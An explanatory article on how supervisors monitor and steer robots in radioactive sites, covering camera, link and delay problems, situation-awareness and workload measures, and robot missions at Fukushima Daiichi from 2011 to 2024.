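# Human oversight of autonomous robots in hazardous sites: how supervisors monitor machines they cannot physically reach

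## Background: supervising a robot in a place no one can enter

Robots inspect, sample and handle material in damaged reactors, working power stations and nuclear waste plants, in rooms where people cannot go or can stay only briefly. A person still directs each robot and is responsible for what it does. The *operator* steers a robot or gives it commands from a distance. The *supervisor* watches a robot that acts partly or fully on its own, and can stop or correct it. One person often does both jobs from a *remote operations room*, which may be on the site or well away from it. That person knows the robot's situation only through cameras, other sensors, computer models and a communications link.

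The arrangement goes back to the 1940s. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a paper on research needs for space, the engineer Thomas Sheridan credits the first modern machines to Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. These were pairs of arms joined by a mechanical linkage. The operator moved one arm, and the other copied the movement inside a hot cell, a sealed room for radioactive material. Motors soon replaced the linkages, and closed-circuit television let the operator sit any distance away, relying on the picture to see inside the cell.

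### Why people stay out

Radiation dose builds up with time, so a worker may be able to stay in a room for only two minutes, or not enter at all. Contamination is a separate problem because radioactive dust settles on surfaces, clings to clothing and tools, and harms people who breathe it in. Some spaces are also too tight or too badly damaged to enter. Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese plant where three reactors melted down in 2011, has all of these problems. *Remote control technology*, a list of needs from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), describes dark buildings, passages too narrow even for remote equipment, and extra shielding that makes it hard to measure the dose behind it.

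In a hypothetical example, a plant needs to know the pressure in an old tank, and the only gauge is behind a thick concrete wall that shields the corridor. A worker could read the dial in ten seconds, but nobody knows the radiation dose behind the wall. The site sends a small tracked robot with a camera, a lamp and a radiation meter to drive down the corridor, go around the end of the wall and look at the dial.

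Most robot supervisors can intervene in person if they need to. *Attune* (2026), a paper on the attention of robot operators, observes that operators often do so, for example by clearing an obstacle or keeping a bystander from harm. Behind the shielding wall, nobody can walk over to see why the robot has stopped, press the emergency button on its back, or lift a track off a pipe. If it breaks down there, it blocks the next machine's way to the gauge. Even a robot that works perfectly may have to stay inside, because it is contaminated and anyone who cleans or repairs it would receive a radiation dose.

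Nuclear teams have turned this into rules of thumb. *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments in nuclear decommissioning* (2025), by engineers at the University of Manchester and the contractor Amentum, gives two: "do not make the situation worse" and "do not get stuck". Teams keep a robot's time inside short and choose machines they can retrieve. The rules draw on cases such as that of the Quince robot, which its operators had to abandon inside a Fukushima Daiichi reactor building in 2011.

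Planning is of limited help because drawings of old sites are often incomplete or outdated. The same article cites a rough estimate that uncertainty in closed cells can reach 300% when one compares the first decommissioning plan with the work that proved necessary. A robot may therefore be the first to find, for example, that a wall extends a metre further than the drawing shows.

### From the sensor to the supervisor and back

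A supervisor learns about the gauge through a series of steps. A sensor on the robot takes a reading, a link carries the signal out, and a display presents it. The supervisor interprets the display and sends a command back along the link, the robot moves, and the cycle repeats. Each step can fail in its own way, and an early error carries into later steps, often with no sign of it on the screen.

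A camera shows only a narrow part of the scene. Sheridan writes that operators easily lose track of where a remote arm is, which way it points and how fast it moves, because video gives them no side vision and little depth. Talha (2019), in *Human factors issues in telerobotic decommissioning of legacy nuclear facilities*, also reports severe depth problems with fixed cameras and proposes a camera view that the operator can swing around the scene. The more common remedy is an outside view, a picture of the robot from a fixed camera or a second robot. Without one, the operator cannot see the robot's own tracks when it is at the gauge.

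Light from the robot's lamp may also reflect off the glass of the dial and white out the needle. According to JAEA, fog shortens the distance a camera can see in the space beneath the Unit 1 reactor at Fukushima Daiichi. Gamma rays add bright specks to an image when they strike the sensor, and a large enough dose destroys the electronics. JAEA therefore lists cameras and communications equipment that keep working under high radiation among the things still to be developed.

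**The link.** The robot communicates with the operations room by radio or through a *tether*, a cable that carries data, power or both. A tether drags round corners and can snag or snap. The concrete that stops radiation also weakens radio signals, so in the gauge example reception is worst at the dial. *A New UGV Teleoperation Interface With Network Connectivity Awareness* (Parasuraman, Caccamo and colleagues, 2017) describes robots lost in real disaster inspections after communications failed. It proposes a coloured border around the video, green on the side where the signal gets stronger and red where it gets weaker. In a maze search, people who used the border found more objects and aborted fewer missions than people with an ordinary signal bar.

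Delay causes less obvious problems. When the picture arrives late, an operator who steers continuously is correcting an error that has already changed. Operators therefore resort to what Sheridan calls move-and-wait: they make a small movement, wait for the picture to catch up, and move again. With a two-second round trip, thirty small corrections add a minute of waiting. Delay also disrupts *haptic feedback*, in which a hand controller reproduces the forces the robot meets when it touches something. If the delayed force pushes continuously on the hand that is steering, the system becomes unstable.

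The operations room may show two or three camera feeds, a radiation reading, a battery level and a *digital model*, a three-dimensional computer model of the site and the robot built from scans, drawings and sensor readings. Somebody has to combine them. JAEA would like a single live screen to show the robot's position and the dose there. A frozen video feed looks the same as a live feed of a robot standing still, unless the designers have added a clock or a warning. Similarly, a wall copied into the digital model from an old drawing can look the same as one the robot scanned a minute ago.

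The supervisor then has to work out what the picture means. The camera looks up at the dial from below, so the needle seems to point to 5 when it points to 6. There may be two gauges where the drawing has one. Experienced crews are good at this, and the Manchester and Amentum engineers credit them with finishing most jobs despite poor video, sometimes while controlling several arms at once. But interpreting the picture takes attention that driving also needs. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022), an account of a German field exercise, points out that the operator must make sense of the robot's surroundings while running it. Parasuraman and colleagues cite earlier work in which operators spent up to 49% of mission time making sense of the surroundings.

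Parasuraman and colleagues explain that operators of most remotely driven vehicles must keep track of two angles, the camera's relative to the vehicle and the vehicle's relative to the room. Suppose an operator has turned the camera left to face a gauge. The operator pushes the stick forward to get closer, but the robot drives in the direction its body faces, past the gauge and into a pipe outside the camera's view. The stop command then has to cross the same delayed link. If the link drops, the only protection left is whatever the engineers programmed beforehand, such as halting or backing out along the route.

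### How much the robot does by itself

*Teleoperation* means controlling a robot's movements by hand from a distance, as a child does with a radio-controlled car. In the example, the operator steers with the stick all the way to the gauge and back, and the robot does only what the operator commands.

Sheridan contrasts this with *supervisory control*, an idea he took from how a boss directs human staff. The person gives a computer goals, limits and contingency plans. The computer carries them out using its own sensors, and reports progress and problems. The encyclopedia article *Supervisory control* quotes his strict definition, in which people are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information". Home heating is a familiar example, in which the householder sets a temperature and checks the reading now and then while the thermostat does the switching. Supervisory control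 doesn't require distance, but distance makes it attractive. As Sheridan recounts, experiments in the 1960s showed that it avoids the delay problem, because the robot makes the quick corrections itself and only the slow instructions cross the link.

*Supervised autonomy* is the version that matters most for robots in hazardous sites. The robot carries out a task by itself while a person watches and can step in, much as a driver keeps a foot over the brake while a car parks itself. The supervisor would click on the gauge in the digital model, and the robot would plan a route, drive it and point the camera, with the supervisor ready to halt it at the corner.

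Many machines fall between these. The Manchester and Amentum engineers describe increasing levels of assistance, starting with small things such as restricting an arm to movement in one plane. The next level is automatic collision avoidance, followed by pre-programmed actions like "return to initial position". At higher levels, control can pass between the operator and the robot during a task, which many researchers call *variable autonomy*. Rules slow the move to higher levels. The same engineers note that the United Kingdom and most other countries often require the operator to have complete control of a remote vehicle or tool, so any assisted mode must let the operator take over smoothly when it fails.

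There is still a good case for giving the robot more autonomy. In Talha's experiments, steering a manipulator by hand through camera views was extremely slow and difficult, and people varied widely in aptitude. The results suggested that automatic methods such as camera-guided grasping help significantly. The worry is that the supervisor may lose track of the situation while the robot does the work, and then have to take over in a hurry.

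### Situation awareness and workload

To settle such questions researchers need to measure what the supervisor knows and how hard the supervisor is working. The first of these is *situation awareness*. The usual definition comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, and Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, found all of them relying on it. It has three levels:

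1. Perception of what is there. The needle is at 6, and the tether runs round the end of the wall.
2. Comprehension of what it means. Six is high for this tank, and the tether is rubbing on a sharp edge.
3. Projection of what comes next. If the robot turns left on the way out, the tether will catch.

Critics find the levels of situation awareness too neat. Moens and colleagues quote one who called it "just a label" for a variety of mental activities. The levels are still useful to a supervisor, because a good camera can provide the first without the other two.

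The best-supported way to measure situation awareness is the *freeze probe*. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes the method for pilots. The experimenter stops a simulator at a random moment, blanks every display, asks questions about the current state and compares the answers with the truth. For the gauge run, the experimenter might ask which way the robot is facing, how far away the wall is and where the tether is. Moens and colleagues report a meta-analysis of the standard version, SAGAT, in which it detected the expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as its designers intended.

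Some researchers object that blanking the screen to question people tests their memory. *Measuring Driver Perception* makes this objection and adds that the method works only in simulators. The memory objection looks weaker than it used to, because the meta-analytic evidence that Moens and colleagues collected shows no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory. The simulator objection still applies to hazardous sites. No sensible operator would agree to blank the screens while supervising a real robot they cannot reach, so most of the evidence comes from simulators and mock-ups. Asking people afterwards how aware they were is easier, but their ratings mostly fail to match probe scores and seem to reflect confidence instead.

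*Workload* is how much of a person's mental and physical capacity a task uses. The standard measure is the *NASA-TLX*, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. It has six scales, each scored from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A high performance score means the person thinks the job went badly. In the full version, described in NASA's manual, the person also looks at each of the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one that contributed more to the workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, from 0 to 5.

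Suppose the operator at the gauge gives these answers:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 850, and dividing by 15 gives a workload of about 57. Many researchers skip the pairs and use the "raw" version, the average of the six ratings, which is about 43 for the same operator. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing which version the researchers used.

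*Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that nearly 10% of the 2024 papers at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, used the NASA-TLX questionnaire. It is also the usual choice in teleoperation research, according to *Breaking Down the Barriers* (Audonnet, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 74 people in Britain and Japan stacked cubes with remote arms, and their frustration was not linked to how well they performed, so the score cannot stand in for performance. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) questions both the theory behind the measure and the way researchers apply it.

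Another limit is that people usually fill in the form after the task is over, so five alarming seconds at the corner don't show up separately in the single rating for the whole trip. NASA's manual does allow ratings during the task or after each segment, and it suggests replaying a video to help people remember.

Physiological signs such as heart rate, skin conductance, blinking and eye movements fill that gap because they can be recorded continuously without interrupting the operator, but they are ambiguous. Moens and colleagues found that heart rate was associated with workload, yet in two of three studies of display design it was also higher with the displays that gave better awareness. A jump in the operator's pulse at the corner might mean that they have just noticed the tether or just got lost. Eye tracking can show that someone looked at the tether, but that covers only Endsley's first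 level.

These measures can also disagree. Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, had eight pairs of people run a drone and a ground robot through a simulated nuclear plant. When partners sat together but each saw only their own robot's camera, they answered 69.3% of freeze probes correctly, against 91.1% with a shared display. Their NASA-TLX workload scores (42.0 against 38.2, not a significant difference) and physiological signs hardly changed. With 16 participants, a modest rise in workload could have gone undetected, but the drop in awareness was large enough to detect, and a researcher using only the questionnaire would have missed it.

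## Fukushima Daiichi in 2011: driving robots through damaged reactor buildings

The record of Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 consists of mission lists, engineers' papers, press reports and one operator's blog, with no freeze probes or workload scores. The operator, a contractor's employee who signed as S.H., drove robots there from April. IEEE Spectrum published translated extracts in *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* after the blog had disappeared from the web. S.H. is a single witness, the magazine could not reach him, and he had a high opinion of his own driving. But he wrote day by day, and several of his observations about the equipment match what engineers published later.

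All of the robot work he describes was teleoperation, from the door to the far end of the job and back.

### Which robots went in, and for what

Japan had built robots for nuclear emergencies after a fatal accident at a fuel plant in 1999, and JAEA still had some in their shipping containers. Kawatsuma, Mimura and Asama (2017), in *Unitization for portability of emergency response surveillance robot system*, explain that JAEA had had no budget to maintain them and no trained operators. The manufacturer could not help because the earthquake had damaged its factory and the engineer responsible had left the company.

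The first robots inside came from iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Six days after the earthquake of 11 March, the company donated two PackBots and two Warriors. The PackBot, which soldiers use on roadside bombs, is a tracked machine of about 30 kg with a long arm. The Warrior is a related model weighing over 200 kg. In slides for a Tokyo symposium that July, iRobot (2011) described working across a language barrier to train eight people who had never used a robot, while its own staff had no access to the site. Nobody could say in advance what the robots would have to do apart from measuring radiation.

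The PackBots went into Units 1 and 3 on 17 April to find out whether people could safely follow, according to Asahi Shimbun's *U.S. robots inspect Fukushima reactors* (2011). The drivers worked for affiliates of the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). On 26 April the PackBots checked Unit 1 for leaks and read the pressure gauge of the containment, the steel vessel around the reactor. This task closely resembled the hypothetical gauge errand behind the shielding wall. Los Angeles Times' *Japan looks abroad for high-tech help at Fukushima plant* (2011) describes poor conditions for cameras, with a lens clouding over and temperatures of 110°F (43°C).

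All these surveys measure radiation dose in millisieverts (mSv), and international guidance limits nuclear workers to an average of 20 mSv a year. On 3 June, in Unit 1, S.H. and a colleague found steam shooting out of the floor beside a pipe, and a reading that swung between 2,000 and 4,000 mSv an hour. At the higher figure, a person would reach the yearly average in 18 seconds. The dose rate in the surroundings was about 60 mSv an hour. When the operators lowered the arm from chest height to the floor, a metre away, the reading fell to 30. A robot's dose survey therefore depends heavily on where the operator holds the sensor.

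At the start of July, the crew strapped the nozzle of an industrial vacuum cleaner to the Warrior's arm and used the robot to clean radioactive dust off a floor in Unit 3. S.H. measured an average drop of about 10% the next day and thought the cleaning worthwhile, but the roboticist Hajime Asama writes in *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning* (2021) that it had little effect.

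The Warrior was too big for the stair landings and the PackBot climbed stairs only with difficulty, so Quince took on the upper floors. Quince was a Japanese rescue robot with four swivelling tracked legs, from the Chiba Institute of Technology, Tohoku University and others. On its first mission, on 24 June, it was meant to lower a water gauge into a flooded basement but got stuck on a stair landing, Deccan Herald reported. On 8 July it climbed to the third floor of Unit 2. It was the first robot to go upstairs in the reactor buildings, according to *Deployment of Robotics to stabilize the accident at Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (Arahata, 2016), a review by a TEPCO engineer.

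| Robot | Main work inside the buildings, 2011 | Link | What the operator saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| PackBot | Surveys of ground floors; opening doors; watching other machines | Radio, sometimes relayed by a second PackBot | Four or five cameras, two on screen at a time |
| Warrior | Vacuuming and shifting obstacles in Unit 3 | Radio, relayed by a PackBot | Its own cameras, with a PackBot nearby |
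| Quince | Surveys and dust samples, including upstairs | Cable of about 500 m | Seven cameras at once |
| JAEA-3 | Finding sources of gamma rays in Unit 2 | Cable of 50 m | No driving camera; a PackBot's picture |

The weak point of the robots at Fukushima Daiichi was their communication link, and radiation stopped none of them. Eiji Koyanagi (2012), Quince's chief developer, writes in *災害対応ロボットの実用化と課題*, an article on putting disaster robots to practical use, that his team exposed the robot's electronics to gamma rays before sending it in. Most parts still worked after 200,000 mSv, although a laser scanner failed at about 124,000 mSv and a small camera began to lose its colours at 169,000 mSv. The team had only one sample of each part, which Koyanagi admits is limited evidence. Still, a three-hour mission exposed Quince to less than 100 mSv, so they left off the heavy shielding that would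 have slowed it down. Kawatsuma, in *Nuclearized Robotics*, counts more than 20 robots at the site up to mid-December 2011, of which two did not return, and no accidents due to radiation.

### Where the operators sat

Crews could easily control outdoor machines from a distance. From an earthquake-proof building, they used a wireless network to steer the booms of the concrete pumps that sprayed cooling water, watching video from the boom's tip. Inside the reactor buildings, concrete blocked radio signals, so operators had to get close to the robots.

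IEEE Spectrum's *Robots enter Fukushima reactors, detect high radiation* noted that TEPCO gave few details in April of where its contractors had driven the PackBots from. S.H. gives more detail. For the Unit 1 survey on 3 June, he and his colleagues drove from a spot with fairly low radiation. There was almost no such spot around Unit 3, so they worked from a shielded cabin on a 15-ton truck. It had a generator, air conditioning, fine filters for the incoming air and a roof camera that showed the surroundings. They still had to wear protective clothing inside and could not eat or smoke. TEPCO's *Monitoring the joint for nitrogen injection using aerial work truck* (2011), a sketch of a job on 6 July, shows the same layout, with the operator in a shielded car and the robots ahead of it.

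JAEA built its own vehicle, with an operator's box shielded by 80 mm of iron. It was no help at Unit 2, because an operator inside it at the truck entrance would still have received too much radiation. The team had to carry JAEA-3 in on foot from the turbine building next door, through an opening 700 mm square at its smallest and over a walkway that covered the emergency cooling hoses. They split the system into loads that one person could carry, except for the robot, which weighed about 70 kg and took two people with shoulder belts. Kawatsuma and colleagues expected the job to keep people in suits and full-face masks for three to four hours.

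When TEPCO surveyed the basement of Unit 3 in July 2012 with a robot called Survey Runner, carrying the robot exposed workers to more radiation than driving it. TEPCO's *Unit 3 Reactor Building Basement Torus Room Investigation* (2012) reports a highest dose of 5.32 mSv among the six people who carried the robot down and opened doors, and 0.58 mSv among the five who prepared and drove it. Readings in the torus room reached 360 mSv an hour, so sending a robot was clearly right, but people were still exposed to radiation getting it there.

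### Driving in gloves, through a narrow camera

Operators at Fukushima wore full protective clothing, a mask and as many as five pairs of gloves. One operator, S.H., complained that the outfit dulled his thinking. He also had to change the robots' radio units while wearing it, and he never got used to doing such fine work in it.

The controller was a gamepad of the kind sold with home consoles. iRobot's vice-president of operations, Tim Trainer, told the Los Angeles Times that this made the robots "easy and intuitive" for young people, and TEPCO also judged them easy to run in its own review. S.H., however, complained that the same buttons worked the tracks and the arm, so he had to switch between modes. This was a nuisance on flat ground, but on stairs the arm is also the counterweight, and the operator has to move it at the start and end of the climb or the robot flips over. He therefore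 had to switch modes just when the robot was least stable. He found an excavator easier because its levers let the driver do several things at once. A gamepad can be quick to learn and still awkward for a job that needs two movements together.

The robot's camera had what S.H. called "a very limited field of view". The screen also showed a compass and a tilt display. The compass relied on a satellite fix, which the crew got by switching the robot on outdoors. Once the robot was inside, the directions went wrong and S.H. stopped trusting the compass. The tilt display, which he called "immensely helpful", showed a small three-dimensional robot leaning as the real one leaned. A camera bolted to the robot tilts with it, so the video alone gives a poor sense of how close the robot is to toppling. Arahata lists the robot's posture among the things TEPCO learned that operators need to see.

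The crew had no usable compass, so they navigated from memory. S.H. and his fellow contractors had worked in these buildings and knew roughly where the pipes and cables ran, while the TEPCO staff sent from headquarters lost their bearings. One person therefore acted as navigator beside the driver. S.H. gave up the controls to do this on a mission in late June, and he was also to navigate when TEPCO employees drove Quince. In situation awareness terms, the camera showed what was in front of the robot, and the navigator identified it and anticipated what came next.

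But navigators remembered the building as it was before the explosions. On 26 July, obstacles on the stairs of Unit 3 cut short a Quince mission. In May 2012, another Quince's mission revealed that the blast had pushed a door into the room the robot was meant to enter, according to the mission log in Chiba Institute of Technology's *過酷災害対応ロボットRosemary* (2012).

The crew also practised a good deal, on the stairs of Unit 5, which had suffered less damage, and in a company locker room where the earthquake had spilled clothes on the floor. The clothes got wound into the tracks, and the trainees learned to pull them out with the arm. S.H. tried the Warrior on the stairs of his wrecked office, where it slid down and punched a hole in the plaster.

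### Two cameras or seven

When Quince arrived in June, S.H. compared it in writing with the PackBot. Each PackBot had four or five cameras, but the operator could view only two at a time and record only one. Quince showed all its camera feeds at once and recorded them all automatically, at a higher resolution. The PackBot's cameras had less speckle from radiation, however.

S.H. counted five cameras on Quince, but Koyanagi and the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International both counted seven. The magazine's August 2012 list has high and low views to the front and rear, one view to the right, one of the cable winder and one of the dosimeter. S.H. may have left out the last two, which looked at equipment. The screen that showed the camera views also gave the robot's tilt, the position of its legs, air temperature, humidity, direction of travel and the length of cable let out. The operating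 station had two computers and two gamepads.

The dosimeter was an ordinary digital one on a pole, 1.2 m above the floor, about the height of a person's main organs. A camera pointed at it, and the operator read the number off the video. This presumably saved engineers from wiring an extra instrument into a robot they were adapting in a hurry. But because the reading reached the operating station only as an image, someone had to keep watching it, and the software could not use it to trigger an alarm.

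Koyanagi estimates that Quince's seven cameras needed at least 30 megabits per second, which settled the choice of cable over radio.

### Radio, cable and the second robot

In mid-April Koyanagi's team took every radio they had, including some normally restricted by law, into a reactor building at the Hamaoka plant, which was awaiting decommissioning. The radios worked only when there was a clear line of sight between the two antennas. Covering every corner would have required several hundred antennas, compared with the 100 to 250 per building that the plant's indoor phones used. *Emergency response to the nuclear accident*, by Nagatani, Kiribayashi and colleagues, reports the same tests and the same decision to connect Quince by cable.

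A cable carries more data than radio and walls don't weaken its signal, but the operator has to manage the cable. S.H.'s team practised with 300 m of optical fibre on a reel that wound and unwound automatically. The robot had to climb stairs backwards and make a half-turn on each small landing without running over the cable.

The PackBot crews compromised by using two robots. One drove in a short way, pulling a network cable and carrying an antenna, and parked there as a radio relay. The other, which had no cable, drove past it and around the corners. The network cable had no reel, so an assistant had to feed it out and gather it in by hand as the robot moved, which kept one more person near the entrance. IRID's *Robots working inside the buildings at Fukushima Daiichi NPS* describes a pair of Japanese robots that still worked this way years later, with Sakura, on a cable, passing signals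 to the wireless Rosemary.

Operators had reasons besides relaying to send two robots. According to S.H., the basic rule was to always use a pair, so that one robot could help if the other had a problem. The second robot also gave operators an outside view of the first. On the first entry, one PackBot took measurements while the other was used to watch it. Mission lists in Asama (2012), in *Robot & Remote-Controlled Machine Technology*, have a separate heading for "work monitoring", and on several days in July 2011 PackBots did nothing else. Operators also practised using two robots together to get through doors.

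The price was people and machines. Early that summer only the two PackBots could work deep inside the buildings, and a job that needed both was off if either broke down. On a day when all his colleagues were away, S.H. planned no robot work at all, because he could do nothing alone. (How many people a given number of robots needs is a question that researchers have since tried to answer with formulas.)

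JAEA-3 depended on its partner robot more than any other robot did. It carried a gamma-ray camera to find the spots in Unit 2 that gave off the most gamma rays, but it had no camera for driving. To protect the motor electronics from radiation, engineers had also moved them from the robot to the operator's station, at the other end of a 50 m cable. They planned for the operator to steer by watching the robot through a camera on a tripod, and tests showed that an operator could do this. On 23 September 2011, a PackBot replaced the tripod camera. Its operator could move the viewpoint, but the person steering JAEA-3 now relied on a camera that someone else was aiming. JAEA-3 found high, uniform radiation coming from a section of stacked concrete blocks in the shielding around the containment.

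### The truck on the cable

The team nearly lost both PackBots in June because of the relay arrangement. According to S.H.'s post of 23 June, they were working at Unit 3 from the shielded truck, with a network cable running from the truck to the relay robot. The second PackBot was to go deeper under radio control. The team had laid the cable along the side of the road and put out plenty of cones.

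On the roof camera feed, the crew saw a remote-controlled dump truck coming at the robot head-on and a 4-ton truck coming up behind them. The driver of the 4-ton truck got out and began to move the cones. S.H. and a TEPCO employee hurried over and asked him to stop, but he said he couldn't get by and drove over the cable two or three times.

The operators in the cabin lost the transmission two or three times while the wheels were on the cable. A dropout looks the same whether the cable, the relay or the robot has failed, so without the roof camera they would have had to guess the cause. They couldn't fix the problem from the controls. Their only option was to walk out and argue with the driver, which they could do because this part of the link was in an area people could enter, but it didn't work. The cable survived because the ground was soft mud and ash. S.H. thought that if it had broken,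 they would have lost both the robot on the cable and the one that depended on it for radio.

The driver turned out to be an instrument technician from the headquarters of S.H.'s own company. S.H. attributed it to headquarters staff not attending the site meetings.

### Quince on the third floor

On 20 October Quince made its most ambitious trip, from the first floor of Unit 2 to the fifth and back. Nuclear Engineering International reported at the time that TEPCO wanted to know the conditions where it planned to install equipment for drawing gas out of the containment. Quince looked at equipment on the third floor, then climbed to the area around the fuel pool.

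Quince got stuck on the third floor on the way down. According to Koyanagi, the communication cable caught on part of the building, the winder reeling it in also overloaded, and the cable broke. Asahi Shimbun's *Disaster relief robot Quince stuck in Fukushima reactor* (2011) adds that the robot became immobile before it lost communication. If that order is right, the operators for a while still had a working picture from a robot they could not move. By 2012, Quince's screen showed the view from a camera on the winder and the length of cable unwound, but these cannot show where along a few hundred metres of cable a snag is. The operators in 2011 had no second robot in place to go and look.

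When the cable broke, Quince stopped all its motors within a second, as its engineers had programmed it to do. The rule exists because a robot that loses contact with its operator might otherwise move out of control, but Koyanagi says that a robot that has stopped this way cannot come back.

The survey had measured about 40 mSv an hour on the floor where the robot was stranded, so a worker who spent half an hour beside it would have used up an average yearly dose allowance. Asahi's sources expected workers to recover the robot by hand if experts could not restart it, but TEPCO had abandoned it by early 2012, according to Modern Power Systems' *Fukushima unit 2 undergoes survey by robot*. The survey readings survived because the robot had sent them through its cable before the cable broke. The next day TEPCO published dose rates and temperatures for all five floors in *Result of Airborne Radiation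 and Temperature of 1st to 5th floor* (2011).

### What the engineers changed

Three months later the Chiba Institute announced Quince 2 and Quince 3, which it had developed for an estimated 15 to 20 million yen, according to The Japan Times' *Upgraded Quince robots ready for second foray* (2012). The changes listed in Chiba Institute of Technology's *Quinceによる福島原発対応 Ver2* appear to address problems with the earlier robot. The winder became fully automatic, and more functions moved onto the controller. A new screen displayed warnings, which suggests that operators previously had to notice trouble unaided. Carrying handles and a quicker battery change were meant to help workers who had to stand near a contaminated robot.

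The new robots carried a radio as well as a cable, so one could rescue another. In the procedure Koyanagi describes, one Quince goes on the mission while the other waits beside the operator. If the first robot's cable fails, the operator drives the second in until the two are close enough to connect by radio, then steers both home through the second robot's cable. That cable now has to carry the traffic of two machines, so the software limits each robot to the functions it needs to return. The procedure relies on the cable for its capacity and uses radio only over a short, open stretch, where the Hamaoka tests had shown it to work.

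On 27 February 2012 a new Quince reached the fifth floor of Unit 2. Engineers also fitted the rescue system to the Survey Runner. The Survey Runner entered the Unit 3 reactor building at 11:03 on 11 July and went down to the basement, where its cable link failed at 14:09. The gap beside an access hatch there was also too narrow for it. TEPCO reported the next day that the team had completed almost all the planned measurements and that the robot was still in the basement. The report mentions no rescue attempt. A second robot would have had to get down the same stairs and into radio range of the first, in a room where the dose rate was well over 100 mSv an hour at most of the points measured.

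## Fukushima Daiichi from 2024 to 2026: retrieving fuel debris when cameras fail

The robots used in 2011 worked in the rooms and stairwells around the reactors, but the melted fuel lies further in, inside the containment. During the accident it fell out of the reactor vessels, mixed with metal as it fell, and hardened into what the industry calls *fuel debris*. About 880 tons remain in the three reactors, according to ABC News' *A glitch halts again Telesco the robot's attempt to get a sample*. TEPCO wants small samples first so its engineers know what sort of material they will later have to cut and lift.

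Robots can enter Unit 2's containment through an opening in its wall. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* explains that staff used the opening before the accident to remove the machinery that moves the control rods, and that rails still run from there to the underside of the reactor vessel. The space under the vessel, inside the concrete cylinder that supports it, is called the *pedestal*. According to TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026; PCV means primary containment vessel), engineers prepared the opening by flushing out solidified deposits, cutting old cables with a jet of water and grit, and fitting a valve and a shielded pipe on the outside. The *enclosure*, a sealed metal box that holds the robot, sits behind the pipe. When the valve opens, the box becomes part of the containment boundary and keeps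 the contamination in.

### A rod pushed in by hand

The device used in 2024 resembled a fishing rod, according to the press, which nicknamed it Telesco. Push pipes drive a guide pipe through the opening. A telescopic arm then slides out of the guide pipe, tilts, reaches into the pedestal and lowers a gripper to the debris. ABC News reported that the trip took about a week each way because the crew had to maneuver the device around obstacles.

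Although the device was teleoperated, much of the work was manual. Workers beside the enclosure, a few metres from the containment wall, joined five push pipes end to end as the device went in and adjusted its position by hand. TEPCO staff followed the job on monitors in the remote operations room. A photograph in Arab Times' *Robot resumes mission to retrieve a piece of melted fuel* (2024) shows company executives there too, standing behind the plant officials making the final checks.

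Four cameras on the device supplied the pictures:

1. The end jig monitoring camera, which watched the gripper.
2. The camera on the end of the arm, which showed the gripper's surroundings.
3. The camera underneath the telescopic arm.
4. The arm tilt camera, at the joint where the arm bends down.

The first stoppage came from a mistake in the order of the push pipes, not from the cameras. On 22 August 2024, the crew had brought the guide pipe up to the valve when the final on-site check found that the first push pipe was not the one the plan called for. They stopped with the valve still shut, according to TEPCO's *Completion of the correction of the order of push pipes* (2024). China Daily (2024) reported that neither TEPCO nor its contractor, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had verified the sequence. The four cameras could not have shown the error to the people in the remote operations room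 because all of them ride on the device, ahead of the pipes.

TEPCO then reviewed the whole work process, revised the procedures and finished its checks on 6 September. The device's design may explain part of the delay. The camera cables run through the push pipes, so correcting the order presumably involved more than swapping two pipes. Photographs in TEPCO (2024) show staff confirming the new order at the pipes and from the remote operations room. On 10 September, nineteen days after the first attempt, the gripper passed through the valve.

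### Colour bars on two monitors

The crew rehearsed successfully over the following weekend and planned to take a fragment of less than 3 grams on Tuesday 17 September. That day the feeds from cameras 1 and 2 were missing. The monitors showed colour bars, the test pattern a video system displays when it receives no picture, so the failure was obvious.

Cameras 3 and 4 still worked, so the operators could see the arm but not what the gripper was doing. They could not tell whether the jaws were open, how far away the debris was, or whether anything hung in between. In situation awareness terms, they had lost the perception they needed for everything else at the tip, so TEPCO called off the grab.

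The search for the cause began from the far end of the wiring. The signal travels from each camera along a cable through the arm, the guide pipe and the push pipes to a control panel in the reactor building. There a converter turns it into a signal for an optical fibre, which leads to the monitor. TEPCO's *The status of Unit 2 fuel debris trial retrieval* (2024) and, five days later, TEPCO's *Status of the Investigation into Camera Malfunctions* (2024) set out the checks:

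| Check | Result | What it excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the converters of a dead camera and a working one | The colour bars followed the dead camera | Converters and fibre |
| Measure the resistance of all four camera circuits | 110 to 116 ohms in each, close to the expected 117 to 119 | Broken wires, short circuits |
| Take the connection terminals apart and refit them | No change | Bad terminals |
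| Extend and retract the arm to move the cables | No change | A loose cable joint |
| Remove electrical noise from other construction work | No change | Interference |

The swap is the neatest of these checks because it needs no knowledge of what has gone wrong. If the converter had been faulty, a good camera plugged into it would also have produced colour bars. It did not, which left the cameras themselves. Engineers compared the signals on an oscilloscope and found that the two dead cameras behaved differently from the two live ones, but on 24 September TEPCO still could not say why.

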